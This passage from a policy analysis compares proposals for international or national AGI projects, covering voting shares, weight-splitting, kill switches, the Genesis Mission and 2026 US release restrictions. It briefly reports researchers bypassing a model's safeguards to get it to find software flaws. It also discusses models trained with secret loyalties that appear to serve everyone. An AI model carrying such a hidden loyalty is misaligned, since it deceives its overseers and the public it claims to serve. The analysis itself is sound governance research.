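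CERN is inclusive mainly in what it shares. Publishing its results carries little risk because nobody can do much harm with measurements of the Higgs boson. An AI project that published everything would give its model weights to anyone who wanted to misuse them. Designers of AI consortia therefore tend to adopt CERN's funding model but not its publication rule. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) suggests that members could contribute money, compute, data or researchers, and that their rights to use the model could depend on how much they gave. At CERN, access to the results does not depend on contributions.

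Intelsat was more open about membership, but the United States led it. According to *Lit review of some international organisations*, the United States could have set up a satellite communications system alone, but it gave up some control in exchange for the good publicity of an international body. A small group of countries signed interim agreements in 1964. Each country's votes depended on its investment, which was at first based on how much traffic it expected to send. Under the permanent agreements, both depended on each member's actual use of the satellites, so the American share fell as other countries' traffic grew.

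Negotiations on the permanent agreements began in 1969, and the agreements took effect in 1973, ending an interim arrangement that had lasted nine years. Forethought describes how Intelsat then faced competition from domestic satellite systems, regional systems and finally fibre-optic cables, before it was privatised in 2001. Although this competition was good for people who made phone calls, an AI consortium that wants to control the pace of development would have to prevent competition, which requires much stricter limits on rival projects than Intelsat's members ever accepted.

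In reply to readers, Forethought proposed that an AI version of Intelsat could share less technical information with its members than Intelsat did. For instance, it could give the founders encrypted pieces of the weights and give other members none.

The United States may not join an inclusive consortium unless votes are weighted. The literature review gives the example of the International Seabed Authority, which states created to prevent conflict over deep-sea mining. It lacked weighted votes and failed to bring in the United States. The review also describes ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and the European Union. The EU has 45% of the votes and each other member has about 10%, but many decisions must be unanimous. ITER is evidence that rival powers can build an expensive machine together, though fusion power has much less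 military value than frontier AI.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for an AI consortium in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Part of his definition of AGI is that the AI works more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He admits that the details are probably wrong, but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise and would be useful if politics suddenly changed.

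Nine countries would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Taiwan could still invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", as it does in the World Trade Organization.

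After that, any government or company that buys equity and accepts the rules could join, though the draft treaty invites only companies worth more than $1 trillion. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build the model. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it would have a large enough lead to slow down at dangerous moments.

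Under the draft treaty, members would need the project's approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations. They would also have to let inspectors check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. The largest training run today probably uses several times that much compute, so the leading companies would need permission for work they already do. The project could change the threshold.

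Countries that don't join could still be "in good standing" if they stayed under the threshold and did not attack members. To discourage them from competing, the project would give them a share of the profits, cheap access to some of the models, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that were neither members nor in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

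### Could the United States outvote everyone?

The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. Later buyers could acquire the remaining 23% in stages, as the project raised money for successive training runs. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies and individuals would get none.

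Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include what values to give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

MacAskill writes that the United States would have 52% of the votes, but this is true only if all the equity carries votes. If companies buy the whole 23% and their shares carry no votes, the United States has 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. He does not specify whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. The possibilities are as follows.

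| Who buys the 23%? | Does the 10% vote? | Voting equity | US share of votes | Further points the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | None |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the first case, the United States would need the support of every other founder, or of some newer members, to reach two-thirds of the vote. In the third, it would have two-thirds alone, but would lose that share if countries bought more than one of the 23 points. If the 10% does not vote, the United States would reach two-thirds alone once companies bought 12 of the 23 points. It might also start with two-thirds, because nobody would own any of the 23 points on the first day.

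Whenever the United States has two-thirds of the votes, the founders' separate consent is the only check on its major decisions. But the draft treaty omits that consent and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. If the members signed this draft, the United States might be able, on its own, to choose the AI's values, exclude new members and amend the treaty. The omission looks like an oversight, and it would be easy to fix by restoring the founders' consent or by requiring two-thirds of all equity instead of two-thirds of the voting equity. With the second fix, the United States would always need support from countries holding another 14.7% of the equity.

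Smaller countries would have little influence under any of these readings. If every country in the world qualified for the 10%, India would receive about 0.9% of the equity, but a country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board of governors.

### Splitting the weights and switching off the chips

Voting rules would not stop a government from seizing the data centres once AGI exists, so MacAskill adds two physical safeguards. The first is to encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A footnote in the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing.

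Suppose any two of three founders may unlock the file, and the key is the number 7. The project picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 4x, and gives each founder a different point on it: (1, 11), (2, 15) or (3, 19). Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. One point doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could cross the axis at any number. For a threshold of six out of nine, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

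This scheme treats all founders equally, so the United States could not unlock the weights alone, however many votes it had. But six of the other founders could unlock them without the United States, and American negotiators would probably object to that. The project could fix this by giving the United States extra points or by requiring its agreement.

Encryption protects the stored file, but the chips have to work with decrypted numbers when the model runs, so whoever controls the building might be able to copy them. This is one reason for the second safeguard, kill switches on the data centres. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to the switches. Read literally, this would let any one of them, such as the prime minister of New Zealand, shut down a data centre in the United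 States.

MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept this. A softer version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, gives each founder its own fraction of the chips and the ability to destroy only those. That would be easier to accept but a weaker deterrent. If the other eight founders owned chips in proportion to their equity and destroyed them all, the United States would still have most of the project's computing power.

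### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield's partnership of American allies and Western companies would be less open. He thinks it could be more legitimate, secure, safe and peaceful than a project led by large technology companies or by a single state, and also less adversarial and less prone to misuse.

Some of these criteria favour the partnership more clearly than others. It would give more governments a say than a national project would, which helps its legitimacy, and it could concentrate frontier training at a few well-guarded sites. But China would probably not find an alliance of its rivals much less adversarial than a purely American project.

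Belfield would build the partnership in five phases. The members would agree on a pilot project, run it, and gradually increase their investment depending on how it went. Only then would they bring in the remaining frontier projects, and the last phase would be agreements with adversaries. This would let members find out whether they work badly together before investing heavily, whereas MacAskill's founders would have to settle the whole constitution at the beginning. The drawback is that private companies would keep training rival models until the fourth phase, so the partnership would not control the frontier before then.

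The incentive to take part would be access to advanced chips. Belfield proposes a companion treaty, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could import these chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. He thinks the chip supply chain is concentrated enough for this to work. Each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

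All of this depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if scaling stopped working, or if better algorithms or training across scattered data centres let smaller groups catch up.

### Could other countries do it without the United States?

The Oxford blueprint has 29 authors, among them the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. It proposes a frontier project for what Abecassis and colleagues call "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some chips but too few resources to keep up alone. They argue that without such a project, these countries must either rely on American or Chinese models, whose suppliers might cut them off, or use less AI and fall behind.

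The economic argument for pooling is that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, so twenty countries that share a model each pay a small part of the bill. The cost of using the model rises with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own use. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading computing cluster would cost $20.6 billion by 2028. They warn that the method behind these figures is not very reliable, and other forecasts they cite are higher.

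Compute is the weakest part of the blueprint's case. In a dataset from October 2025, the United States had the equivalent of about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. The blueprint relies on planned growth. In the EU, five "gigafactories" are supposed to have more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027, as part of public commitments worth over €20 billion.

If the five gigafactories had 500,000 chips as good as the H100 and used all of them for one training run, they could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations, given the running time and efficiency that Berg and Ho assumed for an American project. That is a little less than the largest run probably uses today, and about a sixth of what the largest run would use at the end of 2027 if the trend continued. Newer chips would narrow the gap. But the sites would have to work as one computer, and no chips would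 be left for experiments or for serving users. The whole €20 billion is only about 3% of the four largest American technology companies' capital spending this year.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that the bridge powers need not match American spending. They point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, which came fairly close to the frontier with less money. They would have the project focus on new algorithms and reliability instead of size. Banks and hospitals need AI they can trust, and they think companies have neglected this market. A project that does not have to please shareholders could also spend more on research that takes longer to produce results.

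The argument from talent is more promising, though its main statistic overstates the case. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 come from or currently work in a country other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have lived in California for decades, and writing a famous paper does not prove that someone can run a frontier training effort. Still, Meta appears to have struggled despite its abundant compute, partly because it had too few leading researchers. According to the blueprint, high salaries, a public purpose and shared control could bring many researchers home.

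Data is a smaller obstacle. Most training data is already public. The expensive part is paying experts to label examples and check answers, and members could share that cost.

The project could go ahead without the United States as a member, but it would still need American permission to buy chips. Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can keep buying advanced chips, which in practice are largely American products. A US government that disliked the project could restrict exports before the gigafactories were full.

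Even if the partnership never reached the frontier, its members would have trained more engineers, collected useful data and built computing centres that they could use for something else. This makes the plan a reasonable investment for countries unsure how important AI will be. But according to the proposal, only models that compete with the best would end members' dependence on foreign suppliers.

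### The Genesis Mission

The United States already has a government-led AI consortium with broad membership, although it does not build frontier models. In an executive order of 24 November 2025, President Trump called for a national effort comparable to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition" (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). The Department of Energy, which inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories, would run it.

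The order required the Department of Energy to build a platform that connects government supercomputers, scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. Officials had 60 days to choose at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on one of them. The department's stated goal, on its *Genesis Mission* website, is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Unlike Groves, who had unlimited funds, the officials could spend only what Congress had appropriated.

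The Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, 2026). RTI International, a non-profit contractor, administers it through a unit called TechWerx. Members run working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. By July the consortium included the department's 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons sites and 41 companies and non-profit organisations, and the department was starting to bring in universities (Department of Energy, 2026).

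Members contribute computing power, AI credits, expertise or other support. Apadula's *The Genesis Mission* explains that in return they can use shared computers, data and laboratories, on terms they negotiate project by project. Companies, non-profits and universities are eligible to join, but none has a right to membership. Organisations can apply for grants without joining. The president's order requires strict vetting of everyone who uses the platform, and outside partners must follow rules on classified information and exports.

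The Genesis Mission's first grant competition drew more than 5,000 applications from over 800 institutions. In July the Department of Energy chose 278 projects, about one application in 18, for award negotiations (The Quantum Insider, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected*, 2026). The competition was worth up to $293 million, or about $1 million per project. The winning teams included more companies than universities, laboratories or non-profits, partly because large teams had to include a private partner.

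In October, 11 firms pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. A Chinese news report, *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元，特朗普政府借AI推动联邦科研* (凤凰网, 2026), adds that Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. Credits are of little use to a laboratory if paying customers have taken all the chips, and the Chinese report says it is unclear how the firms will reserve computing power for scientists when it is so scarce.

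Foreign governments can also take part. Smith (2026), in *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission*, mentions a $1 billion partnership with Japan, and the order requires officials to look for other opportunities for scientific collaboration abroad.

### Does the Genesis Mission direct frontier AI?

The Genesis Mission meets neither condition for state direction of frontier AI, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Mission officials do not decide when OpenAI or Google starts or stops training its next model. The companies are offering tools, credits and access to models, but the programme does not oblige them to hand over the weights of their best models.

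The department does direct the development of some of its own models. The order calls for "domain-specific foundation models" trained on data from a field such as chemistry or materials science, and for AI agents that can plan and run experiments. These could be very valuable, but they are not the most capable general-purpose systems.

The closest thing to an exception is a group led by Argonne National Laboratory that aims to build self-improving AI models for several branches of science. Zhang (2025) reported that the group received $30 million, less than 3% of the projected cost of this year's leading training run. It is therefore unlikely to reach the frontier by scaling up, though it might find a better method.

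The Genesis Mission is therefore mainly a programme for using AI in science. It could become more than that, because it gives the government secure computers, a system for vetting outsiders and working relationships with most of the important companies. But the government would first need far more compute and a new agreement on control. The $2.4 billion that the firms pledged is about 0.3% of what the four largest technology companies are spending in 2026.

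The consortium shows that rivals will join a common project when they give up little. OpenAI and Anthropic could not complete a deal to test each other's models, yet both contribute to Genesis. Anthropic did so only months after the administration moved to ban it from government work. The companies keep their model weights and customers, and thousands of scientists try their products. Their participation is not evidence that they would as readily pool their training secrets or accept a vote on when to deploy.

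### Bureaucracy, free riding and American dominance

Critics of international projects expect them to be slow. Forethought accepts that this is a real drawback, because a bureaucratic project could fall behind its competitors or handle dangerous AI incompetently. In the introduction to its series on the subject, Forethought replies that other countries need influence over only a few decisions, while the United States manages everything else day to day. Abecassis and colleagues would similarly let appointed managers operate freely under the members' oversight.

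MacAskill's draft treaty weakens this reply. It lists nine kinds of major decision, and although some would be rare, such as amending the treaty, the members would also need two-thirds of the votes each time they wanted to deploy a model or enforce the rules against someone. It would be faster to agree on safety tests in advance and let the managers deploy any model that passed.

Free riding is a problem for any project that shares its benefits with countries that did not pay. In MacAskill's plan, countries in good standing get 10% of the equity for free, so the other shareholders have to pay about a ninth more than they otherwise would. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the paying shareholders split that in proportion to their equity, the United States would pay about $580 billion, or 1.9% of one year's GDP. This is nearly five times the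 share of GDP the Manhattan Project took in its most expensive year.

MacAskill answers that countries with free shares profit from the project, so they have less reason to steal the weights, cut corners on safety or start a rival project. Paying members also get more than countries in good standing, including votes, the right to buy advanced chips and profits in proportion to their investment. This seems persuasive for most countries, which could not build frontier AI anyway and would lose a lot if the members cut off trade. It is less persuasive for China, which makes some of its own chips and might prefer to compete.

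Belfield expects free riding to become harder over time, because states that have accepted regulation will want others to accept it too and will press to close loopholes. That is plausible once most producers of chips and models have joined, but the first few members would have little protection until then.

American dominance is the hardest objection to answer. MacAskill admits that his founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's people. He defends it as the best deal the United States might accept, since the most likely alternative is that American companies or the American government control AGI without any treaty. Bostrom's plan to sell shares in AI companies worldwide would spread the profits even more widely, but it would not give foreign governments this kind of veto.

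Other countries have some bargaining power. The Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan, South Korea and Germany supply other essential parts of the industry. MacAskill suggests that these countries form a coalition before negotiating with the United States. They could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold equipment, close their markets to American AI or sell to China. He thinks these threats would become believable only if governments expected superintelligence soon. He considers that less likely than American leaders seeing AI as something like electricity or the internet. He has also become more doubtful that an international project is desirable, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe.

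The United States accepted a smaller share of Intelsat as the system grew, which gives other countries some reason to hope it would do the same in an AGI consortium. But dominating satellite communications gave the United States far less power than AGI might. MacAskill's treaty is also meant to be temporary, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Until then, any amendment would need two-thirds of the votes, so the United States could block any proposal to reduce its share.

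## Who gets access to the AI, and who controls it?

A government or company with a stake in an AI project can receive up to five things: use of the finished model, a copy of the weights, the research findings, a share of the revenue, and a vote or veto over decisions. Much of their value depends on whether the host can take them back. The host is the government with legal power over the developers and most of the data centres, which at present would usually be the United States.

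Use of a model is the form of access the host can cut off most easily, because the developer can stop answering customers' requests. A country that holds the weights can keep running the model after a dispute if it has enough chips, although its copy will soon fall behind the newest version. Research findings stay with the people who learned them, but they mostly help countries that can train their own models. A vote matters only while the people who run the data centres obey the result. A small member might prefer a veto on one question it cares about, such as military use, to 1% of the votes on everything.

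| What someone can receive | Manhattan Project model | Exclusive consortium | Inclusive consortium | Can the host take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | The government, and anyone it allows | Members; perhaps paying customers | Members and often non-members | Yes, at once |
| Model weights | The government, perhaps also its contractor | All members or only the leading one | Perhaps nobody outright; founders might hold encrypted pieces | Not from a holder with its own chips |
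| Research findings | Cleared staff who need them | Members first, outsiders later or never | Members; safety research perhaps for everyone | No |
| Revenue | The government, after it pays contractors | Members, in agreed shares | Members, with a portion for outsiders | Future payments only |
| Vote or veto | Nobody outside the government | Members, often with one in the lead | Members, usually weighted by contribution | Not legally, but the host can ignore the result |

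### Britain and the atomic bomb

A host can also change the terms after its partners have contributed, as the United States did with Britain. In 1941 British scientists were ahead in working out how to build a bomb, and in October Roosevelt suggested to Winston Churchill that their countries coordinate the work or even run it jointly. British officials were slow to take up the offer, partly because they thought they had more to give than to gain. By mid-1942 the Americans had overtaken them. In January 1943 Conant limited the exchange to information that Britain could use during the war, which cut Britain off from most of the work on factories.

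Churchill pressed Roosevelt for months to restore the exchange, and on 19 August 1943 they signed the Quebec Agreement. Each country promised never to use the bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or tell anyone else about it without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the collaboration. Scientists working on the same part of the research could exchange everything, but sharing information about large factories would need case-by-case arrangements. Britain also gave up any postwar commercial advantage beyond what the American president considered fair.

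Britain therefore got research findings and a veto, but no bombs and no secure claim on the revenue. It sent a scientific mission under the physicist James Chadwick. About two dozen of its members worked at Los Alamos, and others helped with uranium separation. The British scientists learned a lot about bomb design but much less about how to produce plutonium.

The veto gave Britain little power in practice. British representatives consented to the bombing of Japan at a committee meeting on 4 July 1945, when preparations were already far advanced, and their consent seems to have been mostly a formality.

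Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war until both countries decided to end it. But Roosevelt died the following April, and American officials could not at first find their copy of the agreement because it had been misfiled. In August 1946 the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act, banned sharing information about atomic weapons with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret. Britain gave up its veto in January 1948 and tested its own bomb in October 1952, but did not regain a full exchange of information until 1958.

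A junior partner in an AI project could draw two lessons from Britain's experience. One is to have the agreement published and approved by the American legislature, so that Congress cannot break it by accident, though Congress could still pass a later law that conflicts with a treaty. The other is to put its own engineers on the training team. The McMahon Act ended the exchange, but the British scientists kept what they had learned, and William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, went on to lead the design of Britain's bomb. A partner that had only used a finished model through an interface would have almost no such knowledge to keep.

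### Who could use the newest models in 2026?

In 2026 the US government began to influence who could use the newest AI models, although private companies had built and paid for them. In an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that directs officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models these are, using classified tests of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. Developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". Developers and the government choose these partners together, and the partners get access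 before the public.

One clause says the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if a major developer refused to take part.

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model a week after the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the directive as suspending access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its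 users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's letter had given no specific reasons that could be compared with it.

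On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique. Access to both models resumed on 1 July. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models, and computing power for testing and research.

OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request before a launch. The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each company's participation, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that their participation had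 been "shared with the government". OpenAI also said it did not want this to become the normal process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration then cleared a broad launch for 9 July.

A week later, CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people who said the government now decided which companies got early access. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. Officials and the leading companies agreed on the framework in early August, but the public and much of the industry could not read it, according to Fortune (2026). It was still unpublished when Conner wrote in October.

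### Is this a licensing system?

In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the government now sets the standards for new models and decides who gets them early and when the public can have them, although no single step created a licence. He doubts that any company would feel free to refuse after what happened to Anthropic. He imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party early access before an election and denies it to the other.

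The Center for American Progress is an advocacy organisation that opposes the administration, and the election scenario is only a hypothetical. But Conner's account of the pressure on companies is plausible, since OpenAI delayed its broad launch for 13 days to comply with a request it openly disliked. However, both companies were allowed full releases within three weeks, and a licensing authority that meant to control the market would probably have delayed them longer. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases if it is based on a clear and transparent law.

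The existing legal basis looks weak. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers export-control law a poor fit for access to a model, partly because the Trump administration had itself rescinded a rule that would have put model weights on the control list. Just Security argues that courts would immediately obstruct any permit system that lacked support in statute. But Anthropic complied at once, so the government got what it wanted without first persuading a judge. The government's threat in February to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic had failed.

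All this is still regulation under the two-part test for state direction. The government can delay a release, but it doesn't decide when training starts or stops, and it gets temporary access instead of a copy to use as it likes. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) makes the related criticism that restrictions just before release do nothing to control or slow the development of more capable models.

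Chatham House also objects that the restrictions shut out allies and their AI safety institutes. Britain's institute had helped Anthropic test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the June directive, as Anthropic describes it, made no exception for British officials. In the same month, European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led pact to secure AI supply chains, while facing limits on their access to the newest models (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026). It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner under the August framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Allies lost access to Fable 5 for less than three weeks, whereas Britain was excluded from atomic secrets for 12 years, but in both cases allies had contributed to an American technology without securing a right to use it.

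### Should there be one Western project?

The 2026 controls applied to companies that still competed with each other. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider what would change if such companies merged into one project. They call their work a rough research note and think it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate too much power.

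They see three ways this could happen. First, a single project would have more resources than any company has now, and no rivals with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Second, it would have less reason to sell its best models, because companies sell good products cheaply mainly to keep customers from going elsewhere. If it kept those models to itself, everyone else would be weaker by comparison. Third, the project would probably become more closely tied to the government, because a president has limited time and can more easily supervise one laboratory closely than five.

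In the worst case, a small group could use the AI to seize permanent control of the country. Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about secret loyalties, where someone trains a model to serve a particular person while it appears to work for everybody. A single project would have fewer independent experts who might notice a secret loyalty.

The main benefit they see of a merger is less racing between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to get ahead. But they think regulation could achieve some of this without a merger, and companies also compete to look responsible. They are unsure whether a merger would slow the race with China, which might respond by merging its own laboratories, or reduce the risk that someone steals the model weights. Their conclusion therefore depends mostly on how important they consider concentration of power. A reader who thinks racing between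 American companies is the greatest danger could accept nearly all of their analysis and still favour a merger.

It also matters how well officials could design a single project. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. Its rules could ban it from political lobbying or investing in the media. But the project's leaders could later drop these restrictions. A company's leaders can't remove market pressure in the same way, because customers leave if the company stops selling good products.

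Events in 2026 support part of this argument. Researchers at Amazon, a separate company, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic could test its defence against rival models. A single project would have had no competitor's system to use for that comparison. Competition also seems to be lowering prices, since OpenAI offered one version of GPT-5.6 at half the price of GPT-5.5 with similar performance.

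But the same events weaken the idea that having several companies would limit government control. The government restricted the newest models of two leading developers within two weeks, without merging the companies or buying either one. Having several projects may be a better safeguard for the public against a dominant company than for the companies against a president.

### Could rules restrain a central project?

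Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features in case the United States centralises AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Several are meant to get bad news to the leadership quickly. Technical teams would report on a model at regular intervals, whenever it showed an ability from an agreed list, and each time its effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more chips) grew by a set amount.

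The size of that step determines how often a company must report. In 2025, OpenAI's safety framework set it at a doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at a sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, OpenAI's rule would trigger six reports, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Hastings-Woodhouse wants reports to begin well below the level of danger at which work must stop, so that leaders have time to react.

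For emergencies, she suggests a channel like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Staff who disagreed with a decision would have a channel that had to resolve their complaint, and a representative could speak for them to keep their names secret.

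Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to show at a formal checkpoint that it was safe to continue. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to approve or block important steps, such as training a new model or giving an AI system wider permissions. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe.

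The project would also have a geopolitics division to follow rivals' progress and prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power. Another group would develop ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI. The project would cap how much of its research AI systems could take over.

This is a sensible plan for leaders who want to avoid an accident, but it is less convincing as protection against the leaders themselves, which is what worries Hadshar and Davidson most. A faster warning system, for example, does little to restrain a president who wants to misuse the project. The board is the strongest safeguard because it could refuse. However, it might lose its authority in the first serious dispute if the president could dismiss its members or tell the engineers to carry on.

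Congress could make this harder if it had to be told of every decision that overruled the board, and if its members understood what they were told. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Bostrom notes that even Vice President Harry Truman did not know about the bomb until Roosevelt's death made him president.

### Would worldwide shareholding spread control?

Another way to avoid concentrated power is Bostrom's proposal for open global investment, in which AGI companies sell shares worldwide. The host government would still regulate the companies, but it would promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Companies could put data centres in several countries so that the government would have more to lose by breaking this promise.

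Bostrom thinks property rights, which courts and governments have long experience of protecting, are more reliable than a new, untested institution. Rich and powerful people everywhere would own part of the AI companies and want those rights to survive. Rival countries could share in the profits instead of having to build their own AGI, though he doubts this would be enough to make China stop.

A country's citizens and institutions might hold up to, say, 20% of a company. Bostrom allows for different classes of shares, so voting power need not be proportional to investment. In his illustration, every share gives the same claim on profits, but a class A share has one vote, a class B share 10 and a class C share 1,000. Anyone could buy class A shares. Classes B and C might be only for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI, and founders and other key parties could get class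 C.

Suppose a company has 900,000 class A shares, 99,000 class B shares and 1,000 class C shares. Class C holders would be entitled to 0.1% of the profits and 35% of the votes, and class A holders to 90% of the profits and 31% of the votes. Bostrom says his numbers are only examples and that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but company founders often want to concentrate them.

#### Testing the inequality figures

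Bostrom argues that even this imperfect arrangement would be more equal than an American national project. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Americans make up 4.2% of the world's people. If they owned the project equally and everyone else owned nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership.

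The arithmetic for the national project is right, and it favours that project by assuming that all Americans would benefit equally, which they would not. The estimate for shares is much less certain. Standard databases do not measure global share ownership precisely, so Bostrom starts from the coefficient for all wealth, 0.89, and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other wealth.

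As a rough check, if a fraction *h* of the world's people own shares and the Gini coefficient among those owners is *g*, the coefficient for the whole world is 1 − *h*(1 − *g*). The table uses 0.8 for *g*, which assumes shareholders are somewhat more equal than the world's wealth holders. The table also shows what would happen if a national project gave part of its profits to people abroad.

| Arrangement | Gini coefficient |
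|---|---|
| National project, equal shares for Americans only | 0.96 |
| The same, with 5% of profits split equally among everyone else | 0.91 |
| The same, with 10% of profits split equally among everyone else | 0.86 |
| Shares, if 40% of the world's people own some | 0.92 |
| Shares, if 20% own some | 0.96 |
| Shares, if 10% own some | 0.98 |

On these assumptions, 40% to 50% of humanity would have to own shares to reach Bostrom's range. That is conceivable only if people whose pension fund or government invests for them count as owners. If only a fifth of the world's people own shares, the two models are equally unequal, and a national project could be less unequal than either by giving away a twentieth of its profits.

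Bostrom has good replies about money. Governments around the world would tax dividends and capital gains and spend the revenue on people who own no shares, and competition between several AGI companies would pass some of the profits to customers as lower prices. He can also question whether a national project would give away a twentieth of its profits. Foreign shareholders in an AGI company would have a legal claim to their share, whereas foreigners could only hope that the American government would give them part of a national project's profits.

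#### Do shares give influence?

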